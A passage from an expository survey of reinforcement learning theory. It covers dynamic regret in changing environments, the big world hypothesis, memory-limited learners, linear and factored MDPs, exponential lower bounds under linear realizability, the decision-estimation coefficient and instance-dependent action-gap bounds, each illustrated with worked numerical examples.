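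Suppose an engineer improves the factory machine so that the fast setting breaks it 10% of the time instead of 50%. The probability of breaking falls by 0.4 and the probability of running on rises by 0.4, a total change of 0.8 per step, which adds 2.4 to B over the three steps. The best policy is now to use the fast setting throughout, which earns 2.81. An agent that has settled on "slow, slow, fast" still earns 2.6, which is 0.21 less in every episode. It can't detect the improvement from its rewards, because they are the same as before. To find out, it would have to keep trying the fast setting early in the episode, and on the old machine each such trial on the first step reduces its reward by 0.2.

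Ordinary regret compares the learner with a single policy. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode:

Dynamic regret = Σₖ [ V*ₖ − Vₖ(πₖ) ],

where V*ₖ is the optimal value in the environment as it is in episode k. If a reward switches doors after every episode, an agent that always opens the left door earns as much as any agent that always opens the same door. Its dynamic regret is nevertheless K/2.

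### Why constant change leaves a constant loss

Mao and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is a changing episodic MDP on which its dynamic regret is at least of order

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) B^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3),

where T = HK is the total number of steps. For an unbroken stream of experience, the same formula holds with the diameter D in place of H. When T grows a thousandfold, T^(2/3) grows 100-fold, while √T, the rate for unchanging environments, grows about 32-fold.

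The proof divides time into segments, each a new hard MDP where nothing the agent learned earlier helps. A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the environment stays the same for n episodes at a time. As in the tree, the hardest bias for the learner is about 1/√n, just too small to detect reliably in n episodes. The learner then loses about 1/√n per episode, or K/√n over all K episodes. The environment changes K/n times, and each change uses about 1/√n of the budget B, so B = K/n^(3/2). Therefore n = (K/B)^(2/3), and the total loss is B^(1/3)K^(2/3).

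For example, with a budget of 1 and a million episodes, the environment changes by 0.01 every 10,000 episodes. The learner loses about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 if the environment never changed.

Suppose the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, so that B = cK. The total loss becomes c^(1/3)K, or c^(1/3) per episode, no matter how long the agent runs. The length of a segment is c^(−2/3), which doesn't depend on K, so the agent never gets a longer relatively stable period in which to learn.

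In the two-door example, the agent loses an average of ½ in the first episode of each block, or 0.005 per episode, forever. The reward switches doors after half the blocks, so the budget also grows by an average of 0.005 per episode. In the worst case, changes within a budget of that size could cause a loss of about 0.005^(1/3), or 0.17, per episode, ignoring constants. Frequent changes that are hard to detect can therefore cause much more loss than rare, obvious ones.

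Even an agent that learns as well as possible has this kind of loss. An agent that tries one door at the start of each block and then goes where the reward is loses exactly 0.005 per episode, and no learner can do better. It still has a loss because dynamic regret compares it with a policy that knows the result of each coin toss in advance. The loss also depends on the changes being unpredictable. If the reward switched doors after exactly 100 episodes every time, the agent could treat the episode number as part of the state and would soon stop losing reward.

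An agent in a changing environment has to forget things that are no longer true. RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm designed by Mao and colleagues, restarts at regular intervals, discarding everything it has learned. If the algorithm is given B in advance, its guarantee is within a factor of H^(1/3) of the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. A version that doesn't require B has an additional term of order T^(3/4) in its guarantee. In simulations of a combination lock that changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts.

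### The big world hypothesis

An agent may also have to keep adapting in an environment that follows fixed rules, if it is too small to remember all of them. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in a 2024 paper that this is the normal situation, and called the idea the "big world hypothesis". The hypothesis, which Javed had already presented at a seminar in March 2023, is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can't represent the optimal value function or policy (Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, 2023). In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they also apply it to simulators and conclude that agents have to keep updating their approximations.

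Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, spending 1,000 steps in each. The action "left" earns 1 in the first room, "right" earns 1 in the second, and the wrong action earns 0. The rooms look identical, and the agent can remember only its last action and whether it earned a reward. Always choosing "left" earns ½ per step. Repeating the last action if it earned a reward and switching otherwise earns 0.999 per step. Although the rooms never change, an agent with so little memory does best by relearning the right action each time it enters one.

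One could also describe the rule "repeat after a reward, otherwise switch" as a fixed policy with a small memory. So whether an agent in a big world must keep learning forever depends partly on whether updating a memory counts as learning.

The big world hypothesis is an unproven claim about which problems agents actually face. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), contrasts it with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that deep neural networks will keep converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers who want to study big worlds have to build them deliberately. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in such an environment, extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

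In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to derive such properties from the fact that an agent is part of its world. They use Conway's Game of Life as an example world. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. These rules can carry out any computation, so some finite patch of cells can act as an agent. Some cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold the agent's internal state. Because the patch is finite, the agent's capacity is also finite, and there are patterns of behavior it can't produce. This much is a theorem that holds for an agent of any size.

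To show that the agent must keep learning, Lewandowski and colleagues had to give it a particular goal, which they call interactivity:

Interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior).

In this formula, K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the behavior. A million zeros score almost nothing, because a short program can produce them whether or not it is given the past. A million random digits also score almost nothing, because the past doesn't help predict them. Behavior scores high only if it is complicated but predictable from the past.

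No program can compute K in general, so the practical version compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of the same predictor after it stops. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing this quantity is suboptimal if it stops learning. But a predictor that stops learning scores zero by definition, so the result follows largely from the choice of goal. The theorem doesn't extend to rewards in general. If a patch of cells in the same infinite grid earned a reward for outputting 0 at every step, it could behave optimally with a single internal state and no learning.

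### How much memory is enough

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) isolates the effect of limited memory by giving the learner unlimited data. In each period, the learner guesses which of N possible answers is true, then receives a noisy signal about the truth. Its memory has only M possible settings, and the latest signal determines, perhaps with some randomness, which setting comes next. The loss is the long-run proportion of wrong guesses. A learner with unlimited memory would eventually find the true answer, so any loss is due only to limited memory.

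Suppose there are two possible answers and each signal points to the true one with probability 2/3. With two memory states, the best the learner can do is follow the latest signal, which is wrong a third of the time. With three, it can use one state for each answer and one for being undecided. If it usually ignores contrary signals while in either answer state, it can bring its error rate arbitrarily close to 1/5. A similar chain of ten states can bring the error rate close to 1/513.

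More generally, Leung proved that the loss for a given problem shrinks at least exponentially as M/N grows. The proof uses a star-shaped memory with one branch for each answer. Signals favoring an answer move the learner outward along its branch, and contrary signals occasionally move it back toward the center.

Leung then lets both the number of answers and the memory grow without limit, with N proportional to a power of M. If the memory grows faster than the number of answers, the loss goes to zero. Otherwise, the result depends on the initial probability of each answer. When that probability is spread over all the answers, the loss goes to 1, so the learner is almost always wrong. Even ten memory settings per answer are not enough in the limit, because the number of wrong answers keeps growing while the memory for each one stays fixed. But if one answer has a 50% chance of being true and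 the others share the rest, the loss goes only to ½, because the learner can always guess the likely answer.

A learner with limited memory can even do best by ignoring some possibilities. Suppose there are three equally likely answers, the learner's memory has three settings, and each signal indicates the true answer half the time and each wrong answer a quarter of the time. A learner that repeats the last signal is right 50% of the time. One that never considers the third answer, and uses all three settings to distinguish the other two, is right almost 80% of the time when one of those two is true. It is always wrong when the third is true, so it is right about 53% of the time overall.

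Leung's model is simpler than reinforcement learning because the learner's guesses don't affect what it sees next, and it gets no feedback on whether they were right.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the environment

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, analyze an agent that does act on its environment, which can be of any complexity. The agent doesn't store its whole history. It uses a fixed rule to summarize the history as one of J agent states, and it runs an optimistic form of Q-learning on those states as if they were the states of an MDP. The guarantee depends on two other quantities:

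- The distortion measures how much the summary leaves out. Take two histories that lead to the same agent state, and compare the optimal discounted value of the same action after each. The distortion is the largest such difference, over all sufficiently long discount horizons.
- The averaging time τ measures how long it takes to evaluate the best policy that depends only on the agent state. From any history, that policy's average reward over T steps must be within τ/T of its long-run average. This excludes traps that would lower the policy's long-run average.

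Ignoring logarithms and constants other than the 4, the agent's regret against the best possible policy is at most about

(√(JA) + τ) T^(4/5) + JA·T^(1/5) + τ⁵ + 4 × distortion × T.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of environment states, which can be infinite. When the bound is divided by T, every term except the last goes to zero as T grows. The last term allows a loss of up to 4 times the distortion per step, however long the agent learns. Better learning can't always remove this loss, because in some environments every policy that relies only on the agent state loses at least the distortion per step. If the distortion is zero, the agent eventually learns to act optimally, no matter how complex the environment is.

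In the example with the light and the buttons, an agent whose state is its latest observation has a distortion of at least 1, because pressing the green button is worth 1 more if the light was green. The guarantee then allows a loss of 4 per step, which is useless when rewards can't exceed 1. In general, the bound is informative only if the distortion is below ¼. This is hard to achieve, because distortion is a difference between sums of rewards over a long future. In the example, though, the distortion is zero if the agent state also records the color of the light and the number of steps since it flashed.

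Dong and colleagues illustrate their approach with a service station. Each customer pays $1. Fast service takes one step and costs $0.50, while slow service is free but takes two steps on average. Customers become rarer if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent state records only whether a customer is present, so it leaves out everything that determines the station's reputation. The optimal policy is to always use fast service, which earns $0.50 per step, while always using slow service earns about $0.09. Two simpler agents that were given the average service times stayed with slow service, although one tried a little fast service to estimate its effect. The Q-learning agent learned that fast service brings in more customers and earned more than either of them.

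Dong and colleagues adjusted the settings for that simulation by hand. With the theorem's settings, the agent took far longer to improve. The theorem's guarantee is also very weak. For 1,000 agent states, 10 actions, τ = 100 and no distortion, it does not rule out an average loss of 1 per step, the largest possible, until after about 4 × 10²⁵ steps.

### Does an open-ended world rule out optimality?

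An open-ended world is larger than the agent and always produces something new, but this prevents the agent from being optimal only if the reward depends on details the agent can't store or on changes it can't predict. People sometimes leave out this condition when they argue that no agent can be optimal in such a world.

Suppose a world has 100 yes-or-no features that all change at random at every step. It has about 10³⁰ states, so an agent would almost never see the same one twice. In one task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the first feature is "yes". An agent state with two possible values is enough for zero distortion, and a perfect policy fits in one line. Adding a thousand new features every day would make the world open-ended without making this task any harder.

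In a second task in the same world, the right answer in each of the 10³⁰ states is "yes" or "no", set in advance by a separate coin toss. An agent that can store a billion answers is right about half the time, however long it trains, and making it a thousand times larger would hardly help.

The theorems show that an agent must fall short of optimality in worlds like the second task, or when unpredictable changes never stop. The big world hypothesis adds the empirical claim that many real problems resemble the second task more than the first. To test that claim on a particular problem, we would have to know how much of the world affects the reward and how quickly those parts change.

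Even the first task is easy only for an agent that already has the right summary. In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, a designer chooses the agent's summary. If the designer had chosen the second feature instead of the first, the agent would be right only half the time.

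## Replacing the number of states with a smaller measure

Langford remarked that people solve very large problems every day despite the lower bounds, and he advised his students to work out how each problem is special. Theorists have since studied many assumptions that let an agent apply experience from one state to others. Under these assumptions, another quantity replaces the number of states S in the bounds.

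### Linear transitions

Suppose an environment has a million states and 10 actions, and the next state is decided by rolling one of three loaded dice. Each die has a million faces, one for each state. The die is picked at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. The agent knows these probabilities, but not how the dice are loaded. To compare actions, it needs only the average value of the states that each die leads to. That is three numbers per step, instead of one for each of the 10 million state-action pairs.

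This is an example of a linear MDP. A known function φ describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, and the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s,a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a) μ_d(s′),

where the functions μ are unknown. The average reward is also a weighted sum of the features. For the dice, φ contains the three probabilities of picking each die.

Chi Jin, Zhuoran Yang, Zhaoran Wang and Michael Jordan, in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019), gave an algorithm that estimates values by linear regression and adds a bonus for combinations of features it has rarely seen. With d features, its regret after T steps is about √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithms, and doesn't depend on S or A. The algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) lowers this to d√(H³K)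 for K episodes, which matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The tabular rate is √(H³SAK), so d² replaces SA. With 10 features, a million states and 10 actions, the agent needs a hundred-thousandth as many episodes as the tabular rate requires to reach the same average loss.

In a related model, the agent starts with d complete simulators, and the real environment is a mixture of them in fixed but unknown proportions. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, proved that every algorithm has regret of at least order dH√T on some environment of this type, and gave an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Since T = HK, the bound is again d√(H³K).

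### Factored states

Suppose 100 machines stand in a ring, each running or broken, and the agent can repair one machine per step. The system has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but whether a machine runs at the next step depends only on its own condition, its two neighbors' conditions and whether the agent is repairing it. Each machine has 16 combinations of these factors, so 1,600 unknown probabilities describe the whole system.

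In a factored MDP like this one, the state consists of n components, and each component's next value depends on only a few others. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) showed that regret can then be polynomial in the number of parameters, which may be exponentially smaller than S. A later algorithm, from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), has regret of about √(nHJT), where J is the largest number of combinations of values that affect any one component. S and A appear only inside logarithms. A similar term for learning the rewards is smaller here. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 400√T for the ring of machines with 100-step episodes, which is an average loss of 0.04 per step over a million episodes. The agent has to know in advance which machines are neighbors.

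### Smoothness

A state may also consist of continuous readings, which makes S infinite. Suppose d gauges each show a number between 0 and 1. In each one-step episode, the agent sees random readings and chooses between two actions. The environment is smooth if changing every reading by at most x changes the average reward of each action by at most x.

The agent can then divide the space of readings into cells with sides of length ε and treat all the readings in a cell alike. But there are (1/ε)^d cells, and smoothness still allows the better action to differ from cell to cell, with an advantage of order ε. Detecting such an advantage takes about 1/ε² visits to a cell, so the agent needs on the order of

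(1/ε)^(d+2)

episodes. For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes with 2 gauges and a trillion with 10. Smoothness removes the number of states from the bound but puts in a number that is exponential in the dimension.

### A few hidden states behind many observations

Suppose the agent watches the factory machine through a camera. It never sees the same image twice, but each image belongs to exactly one of two hidden states, running or broken. The agent doesn't know which images go with which state.

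In 2017 Nan Jiang and others proved that an agent can learn in such an environment from a number of episodes that doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. The agent starts with a list F of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. If the total reward is at most 1 and there are N hidden states, the agent needs about

N²AH³ log|F| / ε² episodes,

ignoring other logarithms. The proof uses the error a candidate makes when its estimate for one step disagrees with the reward plus its estimate for the next step. The average of this error under any policy is a sum over the hidden states of the probability of being in that state times the average error there. All the errors of all the candidates under all policies therefore depend on only N numbers per policy, and after about N well-chosen policies there is little left to learn. Jiang and others called the number of such quantities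 the Bellman rank. It is also small for linear MDPs.

Suppose the agent sees the 20-state key lock only through photographs and has a list of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. For ε = ½, the formula gives about 3.5 billion episodes. An agent that sees its position directly needs at most 1,600 steps.

### When observations don't reveal the state

The guarantee fails if two hidden states can produce the same observation. Such an environment is called a partially observable MDP. An example is the lock in which wrong actions have no visible effect. At each step, either all the agent's actions so far have been right or at least one has been wrong, so two hidden states are enough to describe its progress. But the agent can't see which state it is in, so with 20 steps and 4 actions it has to try about 550 billion sequences on average.

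Even a faint signal makes the lock much easier to open. Suppose a light turns green after each action with probability 0.6 if all the agent's actions so far have been correct, and 0.4 otherwise. The agent can test each action at the first step by trying it 400 times, keep the one with the most green lights, and then do the same at each later step. When the actions are correct, green lights outnumber red ones in all but about one in 30,000 tests. The agent therefore almost certainly opens the lock after 80 tests, or 32,000 episodes.

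In 2020 Chi Jin and others proved that the number of episodes needed is polynomial if any two different mixtures of hidden states produce measurably different mixtures of observations. The number grows as this difference shrinks.

### A queue whose size hardly matters

Sometimes the bound doesn't depend on S because the agent almost never visits most states. Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, study a processor that works through a queue of jobs. The state is the number of jobs in the system, from 0 to S−1, and the action is the processor's speed. A higher speed uses more energy but lets fewer jobs miss their deadlines. A job that misses its deadline leaves the queue and incurs a fixed cost.

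The longer the queue, the faster jobs leave it, so it almost never fills up. The diameter D is therefore at least of order S^(S−2), which is about 10²³ for S = 20. This queue is far from the worst case, so learning is not as hopeless as the worst-case lower bound of √(DSAT) makes it look.

Anselmi and colleagues analyzed UCRL2 with a small change, which tells the algorithm which transitions are possible. The main term of its regret is

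19√(E₂ × AT log(2AT)),

where E₂ depends on how long the queue tends to be when the processor is switched off. E₂ stays bounded as S grows. The agent doesn't need accurate estimates for very long queues, because they contribute almost nothing to the average reward.

The guarantee also has a second term, which grows only as T^(1/4) but contains D². If D is 10²³, this second term is larger than the main one for more than 10¹⁸⁰ steps. So the theorem shows that the number of states stops mattering in the limit, but it doesn't explain why learning algorithms often work well on queues in practice. Assuming linear transitions wouldn't explain it either, because describing the queue that way takes almost as many features as there are states.

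### Good features can be almost useless

Linear transitions are a strong assumption about the whole environment. In practice, people more often hope that a good set of features can predict the values of actions. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that even very accurate predictions may not be enough for sample-efficient learning.

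The environment is a binary tree with H levels, in which a single state on the last level gives a reward of 1. Rewards and transitions are deterministic, and the agent knows where each action leads. The features of each state are a random unit vector in d dimensions. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is close to 0, while the inner product of a unit vector with itself is 1. On each level of the tree, exactly one state lies on the path to the reward and has an optimal value of 1, and all the others have a value of 0. If we use that state's features as weights, the weighted sum of features is 1 for that state and almost 0 for the others on its level. So on each level, a linear function predicts every optimal value with a small error.

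But the agent doesn't know the weights, and finding them is as hard as finding the reward. With an error of δ, it needs at least on the order of

min(S, 2^H, e^(dδ²/16))

episodes to find a policy within ½ of optimal with 90% probability. For H = 100 and δ = 0.1, about 111,000 features are enough to make this 10³⁰.

If the linear function were exactly right, each failure would give the agent an exact equation for the weights. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2013 that the agent could then make at most d mistakes in a deterministic environment. With an error of 0.1, the agent learns from a failure only that a certain inner product is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is true of almost every choice of weights.

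Features that can express the optimal policy exactly are no better. Only one state matters on each level of the tree, so either "always left" or "always right" is optimal for the whole level. A single feature can represent that choice, but the agent still has about 2^H combinations of choices to test. An agent that could watch an expert would need only one demonstration. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem Kakade had described, that the agent doesn't know in advance which states matter.

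### Hiding one good action among nearly perpendicular vectors

Du and colleagues left open whether an agent can learn efficiently in environments with randomness when the optimal values are exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that in general it can't, even with a generative model (*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, 2020). The number of samples must be exponential in either d or H.

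In their environments, the best action is only slightly better than the others in some states. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) uses a simpler construction to show that an agent that learns in episodes still faces the problem when the best action is always clearly better.

The construction uses m vectors v₁, …, v_m of length 1 in d dimensions, where the inner product of any two is between −1/6 and 1/6. The number of vectors, m, can be about e^(d/288), which is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for d = 10,000. The environment has a separate state and a separate action for each vector. One of the actions, g, is the good one, and the agent doesn't know which.

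**The rules.** Let w(i, j) be the inner product of vᵢ and vⱼ plus 1/3, which is always between 1/6 and ½. Each episode starts in a random state. In state i, before the last step:

- action g earns w(i, g) and ends the game, unless i is g itself
- action i earns 1/8 and ends the game
- any other action j costs w(i, j)/3, then leads to state j with probability w(i, j) and otherwise ends the game

**The values.** In every state except g, the best choice is to take action g immediately. If the agent takes some other action j first, it pays w(i, j)/3 and has a chance of w(i, j) of reaching state j, which is worth w(j, g). The value of action j is therefore

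−w(i, j)/3 + w(i, j) × w(j, g) = w(i, j) × ⟨vⱼ, v_g⟩,

where ⟨vⱼ, v_g⟩ is the inner product. This is exactly linear. The features are the coordinates of w(i, j)vⱼ, which the agent can compute, and the unknown weights are the coordinates of v_g. One more feature takes care of the action that earns 1/8. At the last step, the rewards simply equal these values.

**The gap.** Taking action g is worth at least 1/6, and every other action is worth at most 1/8. So the best action is always better by at least 1/24. (In state g, action g earns 1/8 and the others are worth at most 1/12.)

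Until the agent takes the good action g, nothing it sees before the last step depends on which action is g. It can therefore find g only by taking it by accident or by reaching the last step, where the rewards depend on v_g. There are 1.2 × 10¹⁵ actions, and the agent tries fewer than two per episode on average before the game ends. Its chance of surviving each step is at most ½, so when H = 50 it reaches the last step at most once in 2⁴⁹ episodes on average. If we choose g at random, the agent needs at least about 145 trillion episodes to have an even chance of finding it.

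With a generative model, the same environment is easy because the agent can query rewards at the last step directly. Each reward is a known multiple of ⟨vⱼ, v_g⟩, so 10,000 suitable queries give 10,000 linear equations for the 10,000 coordinates of v_g. Wang and colleagues point out that in tabular environments, by contrast, the best known guarantees with and without a generative model are nearly the same.

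The 2020 construction is also hard for a learner with a generative model, because the rewards at the last step are random and depend only very slightly on v_g. The advantage of the good action is exponentially small at that step and grows with each step back towards the start of the episode.

### Which linear assumptions help

Both constructions need exponentially many actions, but planning can be hard with far fewer. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved that about d^(1/4) or √H actions, whichever is smaller, are enough to make the number of samples exponential in that same quantity. For d = 10,000 and H = 100, that is 10 actions, ignoring constants. If the number of actions is fixed and the optimal values of states are linear, their algorithm TensorPlan needs only polynomially many samples, though the number of actions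 appears in the exponent.

The table shows how small changes to the assumption alter the answer.

| What is linear in the features | Other conditions | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities and rewards | None | Polynomial |
| Values of actions under every policy | Exact, with a generative model | Polynomial |
| Values of actions under every policy | Error of order √(H/d) | Exponential |
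| Optimal values of actions | Exact, no randomness | Polynomial |
| Optimal values of actions | Exact, clear gap, with a generative model | Polynomial |
| Optimal values of actions | Exact, clear gap, learning in episodes, exponentially many actions | Exponential |
| Optimal values of both states and actions | Exact in all states | Polynomial |
| Optimal values of both states and actions | Exact only in states the agent can reach | Exponential |
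| Optimal policy | Exact | Exponential |

The two rows about states and actions differ only in what happens in states the agent can never reach. Weisz and colleagues explain that features that are correct everywhere implicitly contain information about which states are reachable, which can be very hard to get. For example, a robot's joints can reach only a complicated set of positions.

Offline learning has a similar problem. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026), the learner has a list of just four candidate functions, which includes the correct one, and its data cover the states that an optimal policy visits. It nevertheless needs at least on the order of

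min(√S, 1/Δ²) / ε

samples, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best. With 10¹² states, a gap of 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 million samples to choose among four functions.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Each of these assumptions has its own proof and measure. In 2021, Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin proposed one measure for all of them, the decision-estimation coefficient. Two years later, Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han gave a version with nearly matching upper and lower bounds.

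Their version can be described as a game. Fix a reference environment M₀, which stands for the learner's current best guess, and a small number η. The learner chooses a mixture p of policies. An opponent then chooses the true environment M from the class, or M₀ itself, but it must be hard to distinguish from M₀:

E over π from p of D²(M(π), M₀(π)) ≤ η².

The squared Hellinger distance D² measures how different the results of one episode under policy π are in the two environments. The coefficient DEC(η) is the learner's average shortfall for the hardest M₀ when both sides play as well as possible.

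If the class contains |M| environments, then under some technical conditions, and ignoring logarithms of K, the smallest possible worst-case regret after K episodes is between about

K × DEC(1/√K) and K × DEC(√(log|M|/K)).

We can apply this to the row of C coins, where the agent flips one coin per episode and earns 1 for heads. In M₀ every coin is fair, and in the true environment one lands heads with probability ½ + x. For small x, one flip of that coin contributes about x² to the distance. If the learner chooses all coins equally often, the opponent has to satisfy x²/C ≤ η², so it chooses x = η√C, and the learner loses almost that much per episode. No other mixture is better, because any other would flip some coin less often. With η = 1/√K, the regret is about √(CK), the same rate as in the proof with the tree.

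Suppose the learner can also spend an episode reading a sign that names the biased coin, giving up ½ in reward. If it reads the sign with probability η², the distance to every environment with a biased coin exceeds the limit, and the opponent has to choose M₀. The learner then loses only η²/2 per episode. With η = 1/√K, the total loss over K episodes is ½, however many coins there are, although the upper bound also includes log|M|. The coefficient therefore measures how much reward a learner must give up to get the information it needs.

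The factor of log|M| can be large, so the upper and lower bounds may still be far apart. The algorithm that achieves the upper bound also has to solve the game in every episode, which may take far too much computation. Chen and colleagues refer readers to a 2023 monograph by Foster and Rakhlin for this more general theory.

### Competing only with a given class of policies

A designer may not know whether any of these assumptions holds. Li (2025) therefore sets a more modest goal in the doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has a class of policies, such as all those a certain neural network can represent, and must find one nearly as good as the best in the class. The class need not contain an optimal policy.

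In supervised learning, the VC dimension determines whether this is possible. Li and coauthors found a similar measure, the spanning capacity, for reinforcement learning with a generative model. It is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in the class can together reach at any one step of any deterministic environment.

For the class of all policies, the spanning capacity is A^H, since every sequence of actions could lead to a different state. In another class, each policy chooses "fast" in a single state and "slow" everywhere else. With 10³⁰ states, there are 10³⁰ such policies. But in any environment without randomness, they can produce at most H + 1 different sequences of actions, one for each step at which "fast" could come and one in which it never does. For H = 20, the spanning capacity is at most 21, and the learner needs few samples despite the size of the class.

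A small spanning capacity isn't enough for an agent that learns in episodes, and Li's guarantee requires a further condition on the policy class. Li also proved that an agent that knows only its policy class may need a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a generative model and even when a single distribution over states covers everything that any policy in the class is likely to visit. Methods that learn value functions can take advantage of such coverage if they have a suitable class of functions.

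### When data suffice but computation doesn't

An agent can also have enough data but take too long to compute what to do. When the optimal values of both states and actions are linear everywhere, a polynomial number of samples is enough. But *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) reports that researchers have proved the computation can take exponential time, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

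Karimi and Tan study a stronger assumption, that action values are linear for every policy in a large class. They prove that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the class is NP-hard, even with a generative model, if the class consists of policies that always choose the action with the highest weighted sum of features. For policies that choose at random, with probabilities based on such sums, the time needed is nearly exponential in d^(1/3), under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of NP-complete problems.

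The proofs turn a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a reinforcement learning problem. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The number of satisfied conditions is a sum of terms with at most three variables each. With v variables there are about v³ possible terms, so about v³ features are enough to express this number as a linear function. An agent that read the entire list of conditions would know everything about its environment, but would still face a puzzle for which nobody has a fast general method.

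Partial observability causes a similar difficulty. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a known partially observable MDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

### Do neural networks meet these assumptions?

Most of the largest applications of reinforcement learning use neural networks, whose features change during training. The exponential lower bounds also apply to networks, because a network can represent any linear function of given features and, as Du and colleagues note, a larger class of functions cannot make the worst case easier. A network may still do well on a task that is far from the worst case.

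The positive results are harder to apply. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work since 2018, warns that the guarantees for linear MDPs require transitions and rewards to be linear in known features, an assumption that the features of an arbitrary deep network violate. More general guarantees usually require "completeness", which means that if any function in the function class is used to estimate values at the next step, the resulting values at the current step must also belong to the class. Steier believes this condition can rarely be checked in practice, and lists guarantees for very large networks under checkable conditions as an open problem. Researchers therefore can't yet verify that the networks people train on realistic tasks satisfy the assumptions that would explain their success.

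One partial test, suggested by Steier, is to collect data with a random policy, fit value functions to part of it, and check whether the errors on the rest grow with the horizon. Growing errors mean the features are inadequate. If the errors don't grow, the assumption has passed the test only in the states that a random policy visits, which in an environment like the key lock are almost all near the start.

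## Why some very large environments are easy to learn

A lower bound in terms of S, A and H applies to the hardest environment of a given size, and others of that size can be far easier. For example, with 20 steps and 4 actions, the lock in which wrong actions have no visible effect takes about 550 billion episodes on average. If the lock instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct action until the first mistake, there are still 4²⁰ possible action sequences, but the agent can test the actions one step at a time and needs at most 80 episodes.

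A minimax bound is the same for both locks because it depends only on their size. Theorists therefore also look for instance-dependent bounds, which depend on other properties of the particular environment. The agent doesn't need to know these properties, which are used only in the analysis.

### Action gaps

The best-known property of this kind is the action gap, the amount an agent loses by taking one wrong action and acting optimally afterwards:

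Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and then acting optimally. For the three-step factory machine, the fast setting has a gap of 0.2 on the first step (2.6 against 2.4) and 0.3 on the second (1.8 against 1.5). The slow setting has a gap of 0.2 on the last step.

A policy's total shortfall, or policy gap, is the sum of the gaps of its actions, each weighted by the probability of reaching the situation where the policy takes that action. A machine always set to fast loses 0.2 on the first step and has a 50% chance of still running on the second, where it loses another 0.3. Its policy gap is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, which matches the earlier calculation.

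Gaps determine how fast regret grows in the long run. When rewards are noisy, an agent needs about log K/Δ² tries to rule out an action with gap Δ, where the logarithm keeps the chance of error small over K episodes. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the total is about log K/Δ. For Δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, that is about 140, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 at the worst-case rate of √K.

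Under stronger assumptions, total regret can stay bounded however long training lasts. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows this for language models trained on people's preferences between responses. It assumes that the best response always beats the others by at least a fixed margin, under every reward model the learner might fit. The bound applies to the regret of the responses that the learner rates highest.

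### Two trees of the same size

An instance-dependent lower bound has to exclude algorithms that happen to play the optimal policy from the start. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, consider only algorithms whose regret on every MDP in a class grows no faster than K raised to some power below 1. For each MDP that meets a mild condition, they calculate the least regret such an algorithm can have as K goes to infinity.

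The main example is a binary tree that the agent descends by going left or right. At the leaves it chooses among A actions with noisy rewards. The agent knows the layout of the tree but not the average rewards.

In the first version, which Haike Xu, Tengyu Ma and Simon Du devised, one action at one leaf on the left has an average reward of ε, and everything else averages zero. Regret is then at least about

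(SA/ε) × log K.

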